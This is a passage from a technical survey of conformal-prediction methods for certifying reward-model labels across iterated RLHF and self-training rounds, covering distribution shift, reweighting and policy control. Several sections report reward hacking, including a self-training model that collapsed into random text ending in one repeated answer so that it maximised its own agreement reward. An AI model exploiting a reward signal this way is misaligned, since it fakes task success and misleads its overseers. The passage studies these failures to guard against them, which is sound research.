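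2. Give each set a confidence value. A pair with both answers in one set gets that set's value, and a pair split between the sets gets the average.
3. Multiply the pair's training loss by this weight.

In 18 comparisons across three base models, three datasets and two training methods, the weights raised the average grade GPT-4o gave the outputs by 0.31 to 1.62 points out of 100. No people judged the outputs.

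For a new prompt exchangeable with the calibration examples, the 80% set contains a correct answer with probability at least 80%. This coverage guarantee doesn't extend to the preference label. Both answers can be in the set while the judge picks the worse one, and the method doesn't limit how often that happens.

The weights are also questionable, because Chen and colleagues treat the set with higher coverage as the more reliable one. Raising the coverage admits answers with higher uncertainty scores, so an answer that is only in the 80% set is less typical than one that is also in the 50% set.

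In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) put conformal intervals around a response's reward score. They train a reward model to predict a range of possible ratings, then use held-out ratings to widen or narrow that range so that it contains the true rating with probability at least 90%. When an assistant trains on these rewards, responses with wide intervals should get less weight.

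Pan and colleagues write in their abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, in which an assistant exploits flaws in the reward model, and improves alignment. Their reported experiments test only how well the reward model predicts ratings. On the half of the HelpSteer test data with the narrowest intervals, its predictions explained 54.3% of the variance in ratings, compared with 52.7% for the best alternative. They leave broader tests of assistant training to future work.

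A developer can use these intervals to label preference pairs with a bound on the error rate, accepting a pair only when its two intervals don't overlap. If both intervals contain the true ratings, the label is right. Each interval can miss the true rating 10% of the time, so the probability that a pair is both accepted and wrong is at most 20%. But if only 40% of pairs have separate intervals, this bound allows an error rate of up to 50% among the accepted labels.

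## Why the guarantee lapses after the first round

A certificate covers the labels that one model gave to one batch. If the developer retrains the model and labels again, exchangeability can fail because the model has trained on the pool, the calibration labels have influenced the model, the responses have changed, or optimisation has found responses that the model overrates. Even a shift that changes no probability by more than 10 percentage points can raise the error among accepted labels from 5% to 25% without changing the acceptance rate.

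The guarantee continues to cover the first-round labels as long as nobody relabels them, even if the developer trains on them indefinitely. It does not extend to a second set of labels.

### The model has trained on the pool

In the running example, the developer accepted 3,500 of 10,000 labels at a threshold of 0.90, and about 210 of them (6%) were wrong. The developer then retrained the model on those 3,500 pairs, which taught it to treat their labels as certain. The model has never been trained on the 1,000 calibration pairs.

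Suppose the new model gives all 3,500 labels a confidence above 0.98, including the 210 mistakes. The developer, now hoping to meet a 3% error target, tests a threshold of 0.98 on the calibration set, where 250 pairs score above it and 2 of those are wrong. The upper confidence bound on the error rate is 2.5%, so the test passes. This result is accurate for pairs the model hasn't trained on, but most of the pool labels above 0.98 are now ones it has memorised, and 6% of those are wrong.

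The developer can find a sign of this failure without any new labels by comparing acceptance rates. The threshold accepts 25% of the calibration pairs but at least 35% of the pool.

Confidence rises because training treats the more likely label as certain. If the model gives response A a probability of 0.8, training on the label A pushes the score difference up in proportion to 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If the developer instead drew the label at random from the model's probabilities, the push would be +0.2 in 80% of cases and −0.8 in the other 20%, which averages to zero. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) make this argument in *Temperature, Not Knowledge* for language models that train on their own answers. A pseudo-label is always the more likely label, so training on it always widens the score difference, whether or not the label is right.

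SSRM, from He and colleagues, has this problem because it relabels the same pool every round. Restarting from the original model each round doesn't remove the problem, because the restarted model still trains on the labels accepted in the previous round. GRAM-R², from Wang and colleagues, avoids the problem by using a new batch each round.

Exchangeability breaks because the model trains on its own labels for one set but not for the calibration set. If it also labelled the calibration pairs and trained on those pseudo-labels, without seeing the human labels, its confidence would rise in the same way on both sets. Exchangeability would then hold, provided that the first cut-off didn't depend on the human labels.

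### The calibration labels have influenced the model

A computed cut-off does depend on the calibration labels. In the running example, the threshold of 0.85 narrowly failed, with 40 errors among 500 calibration pairs. With 38 errors it would have passed, and the second model would have trained on 5,000 pseudo-labels instead of 3,500. So the second model depends on whether two calibration labels were right or wrong, even though it never trained on either.

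Reusing the same calibration set is risky because one unrepresentative sample can cause two mistakes. Suppose the set contains, by chance, too few pairs where the model wrongly favours a long response. The threshold is then too loose, more of those mistakes enter the training data, and the new model favours length more strongly. In the second round, the calibration set still has too few of these pairs, so it understates an error that it helped to create, even if the unlabelled pairs are new.

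The damage from one reuse is limited. With eight candidate thresholds and the option of accepting nothing, the first round has nine possible outcomes, so it can lead to at most nine different second models. For independent draws, a 95% test fails for each of these models with probability at most 5%, so it fails for the model the developer actually gets with probability at most 45%. Dividing δ by nine would restore the 5% bound. By the third round there are up to 81 possible models, and the same correction requires dividing δ by 81, which makes the test much stricter. The real dependence is probably much weaker than this worst case.

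### An updated assistant writes different responses

Developers use the reward model to train an assistant (the "policy"), then collect new pairs from the updated assistant. If the new pairs differ in kind from the old ones, but people would still judge any given pair the same way, the change is called covariate shift.

Suppose two thirds of the labels accepted in the first round are for pairs with a clear winner, where 2% of labels are wrong, and one third are for close pairs, where 14% are wrong. The overall error rate is 6%. The updated assistant writes more consistent responses, so three quarters of the accepted pairs are now close. The error rate rises to 11% and exceeds the 10% limit, even though the reward model is as accurate as before on each kind of pair.

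The error rate above a fixed confidence cut-off can vary a lot between kinds of prompts. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) tested a 26-billion-parameter judge that gives the probability that an answer is correct. Before calibration, 94% of the answers it scored above 0.9 were correct on MMLU-Pro, but only 74% were correct on a set of coding problems. If a training loop using this judge moved from general questions to code, its error rate above the same cut-off would rise from 6% to 26%.

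### Optimisation finds responses that the model overrates

Covariate shift can happen by accident, but training against a reward model favours responses with high scores, which they get either because they are good or because the model overrates them.

If a model scores 16 equally good responses with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1, the highest error averages 1.77. When the developer pairs the top-scoring response with an ordinary one, the average score difference is therefore 1.77, which corresponds to 85% confidence that the top-scoring response is better. But people would prefer that response only half the time. With 100 responses, the average score difference is 2.51 and the confidence is 92%, enough to pass the 0.90 threshold.

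If both responses come from the updated assistant, both scores are probably too high, and the errors partly cancel in the difference between them. But that difference is less closely related to real quality.

Strictly speaking, this is also covariate shift, since people's preferences about any given text haven't changed. But the threshold depends only on confidence, and labels with a confidence of 0.92 are now right less often than in the calibration set.

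### How much damage a small shift can do

The standard measure of such changes is the total variation distance, which *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines as the largest difference in any event's probability between two distributions. If the distance is 0.1, no event's probability changes by more than 10 percentage points.

This leads directly to a bound. Let P be the distribution of the calibration pairs and Q the distribution of the new ones, and consider the event that a label is both accepted and wrong. By definition,

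Q(accepted and wrong) ≤ P(accepted and wrong) + TV(P, Q).

Rahman and colleagues state the same bound for any loss between 0 and 1. The expected value of such a loss is the average, over all t between 0 and 1, of the probability that the loss exceeds t. Each of those probabilities can rise by at most the total variation distance, so their average can't rise by more than that.

The developer cares about the error among accepted labels, which can rise much further. Suppose the threshold accepts half of all pairs and 5% of the accepted labels are wrong. The table shows the worst case for a shift of 0.1.

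| | Accepted and right | Accepted and wrong | Rejected | Error among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration pairs | 47.5% | 2.5% | 50% | 5% |
| New pairs | 37.5% | 12.5% | 50% | 25% |

In general, if the threshold accepts a share a of the calibration pairs with an error rate e, and the shift is d, then

error among accepted new labels ≤ e + d / a.

Because the shift is divided by a, the fraction of pairs accepted, the same shift raises the error limit more when the threshold is strict. With 5% error before a shift of 0.1, the limit is 16% for a threshold that accepts 90% of pairs and 55% for one that accepts 20%. In the running example, where the threshold accepts 35% of pairs with 6% errors, a shift of only 0.014 raises the limit to 10%.

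The bound is hard to use because nobody knows d. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls it impractical to estimate the total variation distance without knowing the densities of both distributions. For raw text, the distance would be close to 1 because two assistants rarely write the same long answer. But the derivation needs only the distance between the outcomes in the table. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) similarly ties the loss of coverage to the shift in the scores rather than in the raw data.

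Unlabelled pairs give only a lower limit on d. If the acceptance rate moves from 50% to 60%, d is at least 0.1, but an unchanged rate doesn't mean that d is small. Human labels on the new pairs can reveal a shift that the acceptance rate misses. For instance, one judge's error rose when *SCOPE*'s threshold moved from RewardBench to MT-Bench, and the size of that rise implies that d is at least 0.09 between those datasets.

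The loss doesn't have to reach the worst case. In one test on the actions of AI agents, Rahman and colleagues gradually added noise to the scores. A fixed threshold stayed within its 2% limit until the total variation distance reached about 0.41, where the bound would have allowed a loss of up to 43%.

For a loop that trains an assistant, d can be bounded through the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of how far training has moved the assistant from its starting point, but the bound is useful only for very small updates. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most √(KL / 2), so a divergence of 0.02 guarantees a shift of at most 0.1. *C-GRPO* (2026), a method that uses conformal thresholds inside reinforcement learning, also starts from a KL bound and concludes that the error in an old threshold grows at most with the square root of the number of training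 steps since the last calibration, so waiting four times as long doubles the bound. Above a divergence of 2, Pinsker's inequality allows any shift, and training against a reward model can take the divergence into the hundreds.

### Why the acceptance rate gives no warning

In the table, the error among accepted labels rises fivefold while the acceptance rate stays at 50%. A confident mistake passes the threshold just as a confident correct label does. If retraining makes the model more confident about everything, the acceptance rate goes up, which looks like progress.

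Sumit and colleagues observed most of this in a five-round loop. In each round, a small language model (Qwen3-1.7B) answered the same 3,000 questions and then trained on its own answers for two passes. The researchers tested every version on 600 multiple-choice questions that were not among the 3,000, using the probability of the chosen letter as the model's confidence. They rescaled the original model's probabilities so that its average confidence matched its accuracy, then applied the same rescaling to the later models.

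Accuracy barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%, but after five rounds average confidence was 4.9 percentage points higher than accuracy. Among the fifth of questions where the model was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. A filter that kept the most confident fifth in every round would have kept the same number of answers each time, while its error rate rose from 13% to 20%. A fixed confidence cut-off would probably have accepted more answers each round.

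Filtering by confidence seemed to make this worse. The model became overconfident by 4.6 points when it trained only on the more confident half of its answers, but stayed calibrated, with a gap of −0.3 points, when it trained on a random half. Sumit and colleagues ran the confidence-filtered version only once, so they present it as a warning rather than a result. Still, it fits their explanation, because the filter trains the model on the answers it is already most confident in.

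*Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, 2025) reports the same pattern for language models that revise their own outputs. Expected calibration error rose steadily with each round, and accuracy at high confidence fell. Recalibrating in every round worked better than recalibrating once before or after the loop.

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking score distributions, rejection rates, disagreement between judges, and examples with a high reward but weak independent support. These checks are easy to run and will catch some failures, but only the last uses outside evidence about whether the confident labels are right.

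### A loop that collapsed

The clearest example of a loop destroying its own signal comes from mathematics. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without any correct answers. Each training step worked as follows:

1. The model writes 32 solutions to each problem.
2. The most common final answer becomes the label.
3. Each solution earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise.
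4. The model updates on these rewards, and the updated model labels the next problems.

On DAPO, a set of about 17,400 competition problems, accuracy on separate tests at first rose as quickly as it did when the model was trained with true answers. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the reward the model gave itself jumped. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which guarantees perfect agreement.

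Agreement between samples is also a common confidence score. After the collapse, a filter that accepted only labels with high agreement would have accepted nearly every label, and nearly all of the accepted labels would have been wrong.

Shafayat and colleagues then kept everything else the same but had the original model label every problem once, by majority vote, and used those fixed labels throughout training. Training stayed stable and reached about the self-updating version's peak accuracy. The fixed labels contained mistakes too, but the model couldn't earn more reward by changing them. A certificate for those labels would also have stayed valid, since the labels never changed.

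A reward model has fewer ways to collapse than a model that writes its own answers. It has only two possible labels, and if it always chose the first response, swapping the order would reveal the failure. The nearest equivalent to collapse is probably a simple rule such as "prefer the longer response", which would also produce confident and consistent labels. SSRM ran for only three rounds and trained on human labels in each, so it should be less vulnerable than a system that relabels its data at each of hundreds of steps.

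### Reward models on an updated assistant's responses

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why even unlimited labeled responses from the old policy may not be enough to keep a reward model accurate after the policy changes. A reward model of limited flexibility can't fit people's preferences everywhere, so training finds the best fit for the responses in its data, and a different fit would be best for the new policy's responses. In a toy problem with two-dimensional "responses" and a very small reward model, accuracy on pairs from the current policy fell quickly as the policy changed, and the true reward improved at first and then got worse.

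They also trained language models to write summaries, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. Ordinary training with a 1-billion-parameter model produced summaries that beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time. Retraining the reward model between stages, with more weight on old pairs that resembled the current assistant's responses, raised this to 73.6%.

That gain overstates the effect of a better reward model, because the method also changes the penalty that keeps the assistant close to a reference version, letting the assistant move further in each stage. In a single-run comparison, ordinary training won 59.6% of the time, changing only the penalty won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%, so the penalty change accounted for about two thirds of the improvement. Ackermann and colleagues also flattened the weights by raising them to the power of 0.001, which turns a ratio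 of a million into 1.014. The summaries are therefore weak evidence about how inaccurate the original reward model had become.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) similarly reports that repeatedly adapting a reward model to the current assistant's unlabelled responses sped up training and gave better results on a separate test set. These results suggest that the unadapted model had become less accurate, but don't show by how much.

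Agnihotri and Kapoor measured calibration directly, and their main result is encouraging. They calibrated their judge once, on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, and then used it to train Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics for 100 steps. Over the 25,600 answers that the model wrote during training, the judge's ECE was 7.4%. Its average score stayed 4 to 6 points *below* the true accuracy throughout, with no sign that the model was learning to exploit it. (Both researchers work at FuturixAI, the company that built the judge.)

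The result was worse when they trained only on problems that the original model usually failed. The judge gave answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. It passed 65% of the correct answers and 9% to 10% of the wrong ones. Wrong answers were so common that, at these rates, about 40% of the answers it passed would be wrong. The judge still ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.89, so a new threshold could have removed many of those errors. The choice of problems seems to have done more harm here than the training did, although 100 steps with a small model is a mild test of optimisation. The judge also only had to assess whether mathematical answers were correct, which is probably easier than predicting preferences.

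### Loops that did not degrade

A loop without a valid guarantee can still work. In SSRM, benchmark accuracy for Llama3-8B rose in all three rounds, and He and colleagues found that Gemma-2B became better calibrated. It may have helped that each SSRM round includes all the human labels and makes only one pass over the data. Sumit and colleagues found that making one pass per round instead of two changed the final gap between confidence and accuracy from +4.9 points to −1.7 and largely preserved the reliability of the most confident answers.

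Shafayat and colleagues also trained a model on only the easiest third of the DAPO problems. It kept improving through three passes and came close to the results of training on the full set with true answers. They could select the easy problems without knowing any solutions, by measuring how often the model's own answers agreed. A confidence filter selects data in the same way, but they applied this selection only once, before training. They also found that known answers to about 1% of the problems were enough to show when to stop.

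*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studies a loop that gets new labels each round. In each of four rounds, a 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human annotators and labelled pairs of responses from the latest assistant to 1,000 prompts. A much smaller reward model then trained on those labels. With the first-round reward model, the assistant's true score collapsed once its KL divergence from the starting point passed about 200. By the fourth round, the true score stayed positive even at high divergence, and the gap between the small model's scores and the true scores had narrowed.

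Keeping the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones. Some overrating remained after four rounds under every design, and most of the improvement came in the first three. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the latest assistant each round, an assistant that had already learned to exploit the reward model failed to recover, even though the reward model had new labels. Restarting from the original assistant each round worked reliably.

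## Reweighting old calibration labels

The 1,000 calibration labels from the first round are still correct after the assistant changes, but they come from the wrong mix of pairs. Weighted conformal prediction corrects the mix by counting some old pairs more than others. It restores the coverage guarantee if annotators would still judge each pair the same way and the developer knows how much more or less common each pair has become. The method works well when the mix of prompts changes, but badly for long responses from a retrained assistant, because a few old pairs end up with most of the weight.

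### Weighted conformal prediction

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, derived the method. The weight of a pair x (a prompt with its two responses) is the likelihood ratio

w(x) = probability of x in the new data / probability of x in the old data.

The rest of split conformal prediction barely changes:

1. Compute the uncertainty score and the weight of every calibration pair.
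2. Compute the weight of the new pair, and divide all n + 1 weights by their total.
3. Go through the calibration scores from smallest to largest, adding up their normalised weights. Let q be the score at which the sum first reaches 1 − α, or infinity if it never does.
4. Keep every label whose score is at most q.

With equal weights, the sum after k scores is k / (n + 1), which gives the ordinary rule.

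The ordinary proof relies on the new score being equally likely to hold any rank. With weights, the ranks have unequal but known probabilities. Put all n + 1 pairs and their human labels in a bag and forget which pair is the new one. If it was pair i, with human label y_i, the probability of the whole bag differs from that of a bag of old data by the factor

[p_new(x_i) × P_new(y_i | x_i)] / [p_old(x_i) × P_old(y_i | x_i)].

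If people judge pairs as they did before, the two label terms cancel and leave w(x_i). Pair i is then the new one with probability proportional to its weight, so the new score is at or below the weighted quantile with probability at least 1 − α. Step 3 leaves the new pair out of the sum because its score is unknown, and this omission can raise q but cannot lower it.

The label terms don't cancel if the relation between pairs and labels has changed. Suppose annotators used to favour detailed answers but must favour short ones under new guidelines. The correct weights then depend on how often annotators would choose each label under the new guidelines, which the developer can't learn without collecting new labels.

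### An example with five pairs

In the earlier example of an updated assistant, clear pairs fell from two thirds of the accepted pairs to one quarter, and close pairs rose from one third to three quarters. The likelihood ratios are 0.375 for clear pairs and 2.25 for close ones. A common factor cancels in step 2, so we can divide both by 0.375 and use weights of 1 and 6.

Suppose the calibration set has five pairs and the new pair is a close one. The six weights add up to 21.

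| Uncertainty score | Kind of pair | Weight | Running total, unweighted | Running total, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Clear | 1 | 17% | 5% |
| 0.10 | Clear | 1 | 33% | 10% |
| 0.30 | Close | 6 | 50% | 38% |
| 0.45 | Clear | 1 | 67% | 43% |
| 0.70 | Close | 6 | 83% | 71% |

For 60% coverage, the unweighted rule sets q to 0.45 and the weighted rule sets it to 0.70. If the model gives response A a probability of 65%, the unweighted set is {A} and the weighted set is {A, B}. For 80% coverage, the unweighted rule sets q to 0.70. The weighted total never reaches 80%, because two old close pairs are too little evidence for that level of coverage, so every close pair gets both labels.

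### What the weights cost

Uneven weights make a calibration set behave like a smaller one. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

(sum of w)² / (sum of w²).

For the five pairs this is 15² / 75 = 3.

The same arithmetic applies to the selective error rate. In the running example, 350 calibration pairs passed the 0.90 threshold and 21 of them were wrong. Say 233 were clear, with 5 errors, and 117 were close, with 16 errors. The weighted error rate is (5 + 6 × 16) / (233 + 6 × 117), or about 11%, so the threshold no longer meets the 10% target. The effective sample size is about 197.

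That 11% is an estimate, and a certificate needs an upper bound. The Clopper-Pearson bound doesn't apply to weighted counts, but Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, describes an earlier method that discards pairs at random instead of weighting them. It keeps each calibration pair with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight. Here it would keep all 117 close pairs and about a sixth of the clear ones, 156 in total. These have the new mix of close and clear pairs, so the developer can calculate the Clopper-Pearson bound from them. However, two developers with the same labels will get different thresholds because they discard different pairs.

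Pournaderi shows how to get a limit on coverage that holds for most calibration sets while using every pair. How much reweighting loosens this limit depends mainly on the average weight in the most heavily weighted part of the new data, and much less on the largest weight. In one example, a subgroup grows from 0.05% of the old data to 1% of the new. Its weight is 21, so random discarding would shrink the calibration set 21-fold. With a 5% error target, that average is only 5.2.

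Pournaderi also proves that some loss is unavoidable. For any threshold rule, there is some distribution of scores on which coverage varies about as much as it would with n / E[w²] unweighted examples, where the weights average 1. This is the effective sample size in a large sample, so the usual formula has a theoretical basis. Even mild shifts can require many calibration examples. If weights go up to 4, the target is 5% and the bound should hold for 95% of calibration sets, one of the simpler bounds needs at least 1,100 examples before its safety margin is smaller than the target.

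### Estimating the weights

A developer who doesn't know the likelihood ratios can estimate them without human labels by training a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, that input's weight is proportional to p / (1 − p).

Tibshirani and colleagues tested reweighting on 1,503 measurements of aircraft wing noise, each described by five numbers. They calibrated on a quarter of the data with a 90% target and created a shift by resampling the test data. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of the test points without the shift and 82.2% with it. Using the true weights raised coverage to 90.8%, and weights estimated with either of two classifiers gave 91.0%. Weighted coverage varied more from split to split than ordinary coverage had without the shift. An unweighted run with the same effective sample size varied about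 as much, so the smaller effective sample explains the extra variation.

Text has far more than the five dimensions of the wing-noise data, so a good classifier may distinguish two assistants almost perfectly. The estimated weights then approach zero for old pairs and infinity for new ones. Even in the wing-noise data, one classifier gave some points a 100% probability of being new, and the researchers had to limit its probabilities to between 1% and 99%.

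Tibshirani and colleagues point out that if a shift comes entirely from one low-dimensional variable, one needs only the ratio for that variable. For example, if users start asking more coding questions but the assistant and the questions within each topic stay the same, each pair's weight is its topic's new share divided by the topic's old share, and both shares are easy to measure. After the assistant changes, the same method works for confidence or length only if labels at a given confidence or length are as accurate as before, and training against the reward model will probably make that false.

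### When the new inputs depend on the training data

Weighted conformal prediction assumes that the new inputs are independent of the calibration data. In a training loop they may not be, because the labels help train the reward model, which is then used to train the assistant that writes the next responses. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this feedback covariate shift. They apply their method to protein design, where researchers train a model on measured proteins and use it to design new ones with higher predicted scores.

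The main method uses the same data for training and calibration. It weights each old example by how likely that example would have been as the new one if the model had trained on the other data instead, including the actual new example. Computing these weights generally requires retraining the model for every combination of example and candidate label, though a shortcut exists for simple linear models. A loop with 1,000 calibration pairs would need about 2,000 retrained reward models, each with its own retrained assistant.

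Keeping the calibration data out of training takes much less computation. Once the trained model is fixed, the calibration data and the new inputs are independent, and Fannjiang and colleagues show that ordinary covariate-shift weights are valid again. Self-training breaks this independence if the same calibration labels also set the first round's threshold. Splitting the 1,000 labels evenly between the two rounds would avoid this but leave each round with a smaller calibration set.

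Fannjiang and colleagues tested the less computationally demanding version on proteins from a virus used in gene therapy. They trained a neural network on about 7.5 million measured sequences and used 10,000 others for calibration in each trial. Coverage stayed very close to the 90% target however strongly the design method favored high predicted scores. This was partly because proteins too unlike the calibration proteins got infinitely large prediction sets, which always contain the true value but are uninformative. At the strongest setting, more than 17% of the designed proteins got such sets.

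### Several rounds of feedback

Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, extend the bag argument as far as it can go. Let f be the joint probability density of all the data in the order they arrived. Given the bag, the probability that example i came last is

(sum of f over all orderings with i last) / (sum of f over all orderings).

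Weighting by these probabilities gives valid coverage for any joint density, even if the data are not exchangeable. Exchangeability and covariate shift are special cases in which the sums simplify.

The theorem is hard to apply because it requires knowing f and evaluating it for every ordering of the examples. Ten calibration examples and one new one have about 40 million orderings. If people's judgements stay the same, the label terms cancel as before, leaving only the probabilities with which the system chose each input. Even then, 32 initial examples and five rounds of one new example each give 33 × 34 × 35 × 36 × 37, or about 52 million, terms. Prinster and colleagues therefore keep only the factors from the most recent rounds. Keeping two rounds reduces the fifth step to 36 × 37 = 1,332 terms, but the weights are then approximate and the theorem no longer applies to them exactly.

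In protein design experiments with 32 initial examples, the two-round version of the approximation kept coverage above the target at all five steps on two datasets, while ordinary conformal prediction and the single-round method of Fannjiang and colleagues both fell below it. With a small neural network, the three- and four-round versions met the target for ten steps, though some intervals were infinite. In active learning, where a model chooses which examples people should label next, the three-round version met the target across 70 steps.

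These systems chose inputs by a simple formula that the researchers could recompute for any hypothetical history. A language model has no such formula, so computing the weights would require training another assistant on a different sequence of labels and finding the probability that it would have written the same response.

### Limiting how far the assistant moves

The methods so far take the new inputs as given. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, instead use old labels to decide how much the inputs may change. They start from a safe policy π₀, whose rate of harmful or invalid actions is within a chosen limit α, and an optimised policy π whose rate is unknown. A cap β defines a compromise between the two:

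compromise policy ∝ min(π, β × π₀).

No action can become more than β times as likely as under the safe policy, apart from a final rescaling that makes the probabilities sum to one. A very small β gives back the safe policy, and a very large one gives the optimised policy. The method chooses β as follows:

1. Start with a very small β.
2. Weight the old examples by how likely the compromise policy is to produce them, relative to the policies that did produce them.
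3. Compute the weighted average loss, assuming the worst possible loss for the next, unseen action.
4. If the average is at most α, increase β and repeat. Otherwise stop, and use the last β that passed.

The system can sample from the compromise without retraining. It draws an action from π, keeps it with probability min(1, β × π₀ / π), and draws again if it rejects the action.

The theorem bounds the expected loss by α plus a term that depends on how much β would change if one calibration example were replaced. It assumes exact weights, but the experiments treat all past policies as one mixture and estimate the largest weight from samples.

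In the experiment closest to a training loop, a small language model proposed sequences in an artificial molecule-design task, then trained on feedback on them. Without a limit on invalid proposals, more than 80% soon became invalid. The method kept the rate near the chosen limit, and limits somewhat above 60% gave slightly better designs than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. In three active-learning tests, the method kept violations within a 20% limit while the model's predictions improved.

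*Conformal Policy Control* also includes a test in which no policy changes. The test uses a threshold to select which claims to keep from a language model's medical answers, with the aim of limiting the share of kept claims that are false. As in pseudo-label selection, this share can go up or down as the threshold rises. The method searches from the strictest threshold and stops at the first failure. It kept the false share within every target and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives. But the paper's theorem requires a loss that changes gradually with the threshold, and the false share jumps each time a claim is dropped, so the theorem doesn't obviously cover this test.

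Nobody seems to have used policy control to collect preference pairs, but it is simple to adapt by assigning a loss of 1 when a label passes the threshold and is wrong. In the running example, the threshold accepts 35% of pairs and 6% of those are wrong, so the average loss starts at 2.1%. Limiting it to 3.5% would keep the error among accepted labels at or below 10% as long as the acceptance rate stayed at or above 35%.

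### Weights for long responses

A developer who owns both assistants can compute the likelihood ratio instead of estimating it. Each assistant assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word), and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole response. If the prompts are the same as before, the weight of a pair is the ratio for response A times the ratio for response B.

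Each weight is a product of token ratios, so small changes to many tokens can greatly reduce the effective sample size. Suppose retraining changes the probability of a typical token by about 10%, up or down, independently of the other tokens, so that the logarithm of each token's ratio has a standard deviation of 0.1. For a pair of T-token responses, the logarithm of the weight then has variance v = 2 × T × 0.01. If the logarithms of the weights follow a normal distribution, the effective sample size of n calibration labels is about n × e^(−v).

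| Tokens per response | Effective size of 1,000 pairs | Weight on the top 1% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 670 | 5% |
| 50 | 368 | 9% |
| 100 | 135 | 18% |
| 200 | 18 | 37% |
| 400 | Less than 1 | 69% |

With 200-token responses, old labels that cost about $1,300 are worth roughly as much as 18 fresh ones, which would cost $23. Even with no errors among the 18, the upper confidence bound on the error rate would be 15%. This is for a small update, with a KL divergence of only 1 per response. Real token changes aren't independent, so the exact figures will differ, but the exponential decline is hard to avoid.

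The developer could cap the weights, for example at 10. Part of the new data then goes uncounted, and in the worst case every uncounted label is accepted and wrong. A cap of 10 leaves about 1% of the new data uncounted for 50-token responses but 28% for 200-token responses, which makes the guarantee useless with a 10% target. Ackermann and colleagues, who weighted old pairs to retrain a reward model, flattened their weights almost completely. That may be sensible for training, but flattened weights can't support a guarantee because they no longer correct the shift.

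Conformal policy control caps the *assistant*. The capped assistant writes the new responses, so nothing is left uncounted. In the 200-token case, a β of 3 would raise the effective sample size from 18 to about 177, and the system would keep 73% of the responses it drew. But the assistant can't move as far from the old one. For small updates, this looks like the most promising use of old labels.

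### Errors that the old data don't contain

Weights can only adjust the importance of mistakes that appear in the calibration set. Suppose one old pair in 100,000 contains a trick that fools the reward model, and the new assistant has learned to use it in 20% of pairs. A calibration set of 1,000 old pairs has a 99% chance of containing no example of it. Suppose the threshold accepts half of the ordinary pairs, with 5% errors, and all the pairs with the trick, with 50% errors. Without an example of the trick, the weighted calibration set gives an error rate of 5%, but the true rate among accepted labels is 20%.

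The exact version of weighted conformal prediction keeps its coverage guarantee here. A pair with the trick has a weight of 20,000, while the 1,000 calibration pairs have weights of about 0.8 each. The new pair therefore has 96% of the total weight, so q is infinite and the pair gets both labels. The developer avoids a wrong label but learns nothing about which response is better. Methods that use one threshold for the whole batch, or that cap the weights, can lose that guarantee.

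True likelihood ratios average 1 over the old data, so an average of 0.8 in the calibration set suggests that about a fifth of the new data has no counterpart in the old data. This check fails when the weights are very uneven. For the 200-token responses in the table, the average would typically vary by about 0.23 from one calibration set to another, even if the old data covered all the new data.

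### Selecting labels with weighted p-values

Conformal selection methods pass p-values to the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. Under covariate shift, the natural change is to replace the counts of calibration pairs in each p-value with sums of weights, which makes each p-value valid by itself. But the procedure's guarantee also requires the p-values to depend on each other in a suitable way, and weights can destroy that property. In experiments the false discovery rate still appeared to stay within its target, but nobody had proved that it always does.

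Lim (2026), in *Almost Controlled*, proves that the procedure's false discovery rate can exceed its target. In one example with 80 calibration points, 8 test points and a 10% target, the rate is 11.36%. Lim certified this figure with exact fractions, so it isn't a simulation error. The example needs extreme weights, with the largest 137 times the smallest.

The failure occurs when a single random draw of the calibration set has two effects. If the set happens to contain few of the heavily weighted points, wrong labels get p-values that are too low. The same draw can also push a group of correct labels just past the cut-off. Accepting those correct labels loosens the cut-off for all the others, including the wrong labels whose p-values are already too low.

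The practical effect of this is less clear. Lim bounds the relative excess by a quantity that grows roughly with √(B × m / (n × α)), where B is the weight ratio, m the batch size and n the number of calibration points. For the running batch, with weights of 1 and 6, B × m / (n × α) is 600, so the bound is meaningless. However, a search over hundreds of deliberately difficult cases found no rate above 1.52 times the target. Errors in the weights are probably a bigger danger for most developers. Those who want an exact guarantee can use weighted conformal selection, which Jin and Candès designed for this problem, but it also requires the correct weights.

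### When the share of wrong labels changes

Choi (2026), in *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift*, studies unweighted selection when the new batch simply contains more wrong labels than the calibration set. Let p be the share of wrong labels in the calibration data and r the share in the new batch. If wrong labels have the same distribution of confidence in both, the worst-case false discovery rate in large samples is

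r × min(1, α / p).

If the target is 10% and wrong labels make up 20% of the calibration data but 80% of the batch, the FLR can reach 40%. In the running example, where p is 20%, the FLR could reach 15% if the share of wrong labels rose to 30%. The target still holds if the old data were at least as hard as the new, so a developer who can choose should calibrate on the harder set.

The inflation comes from the correction factor that Conformal Labeling calculates from the share of wrong calibration labels. Dropping the factor makes the limit hold for any r, but the method then accepts far fewer labels.

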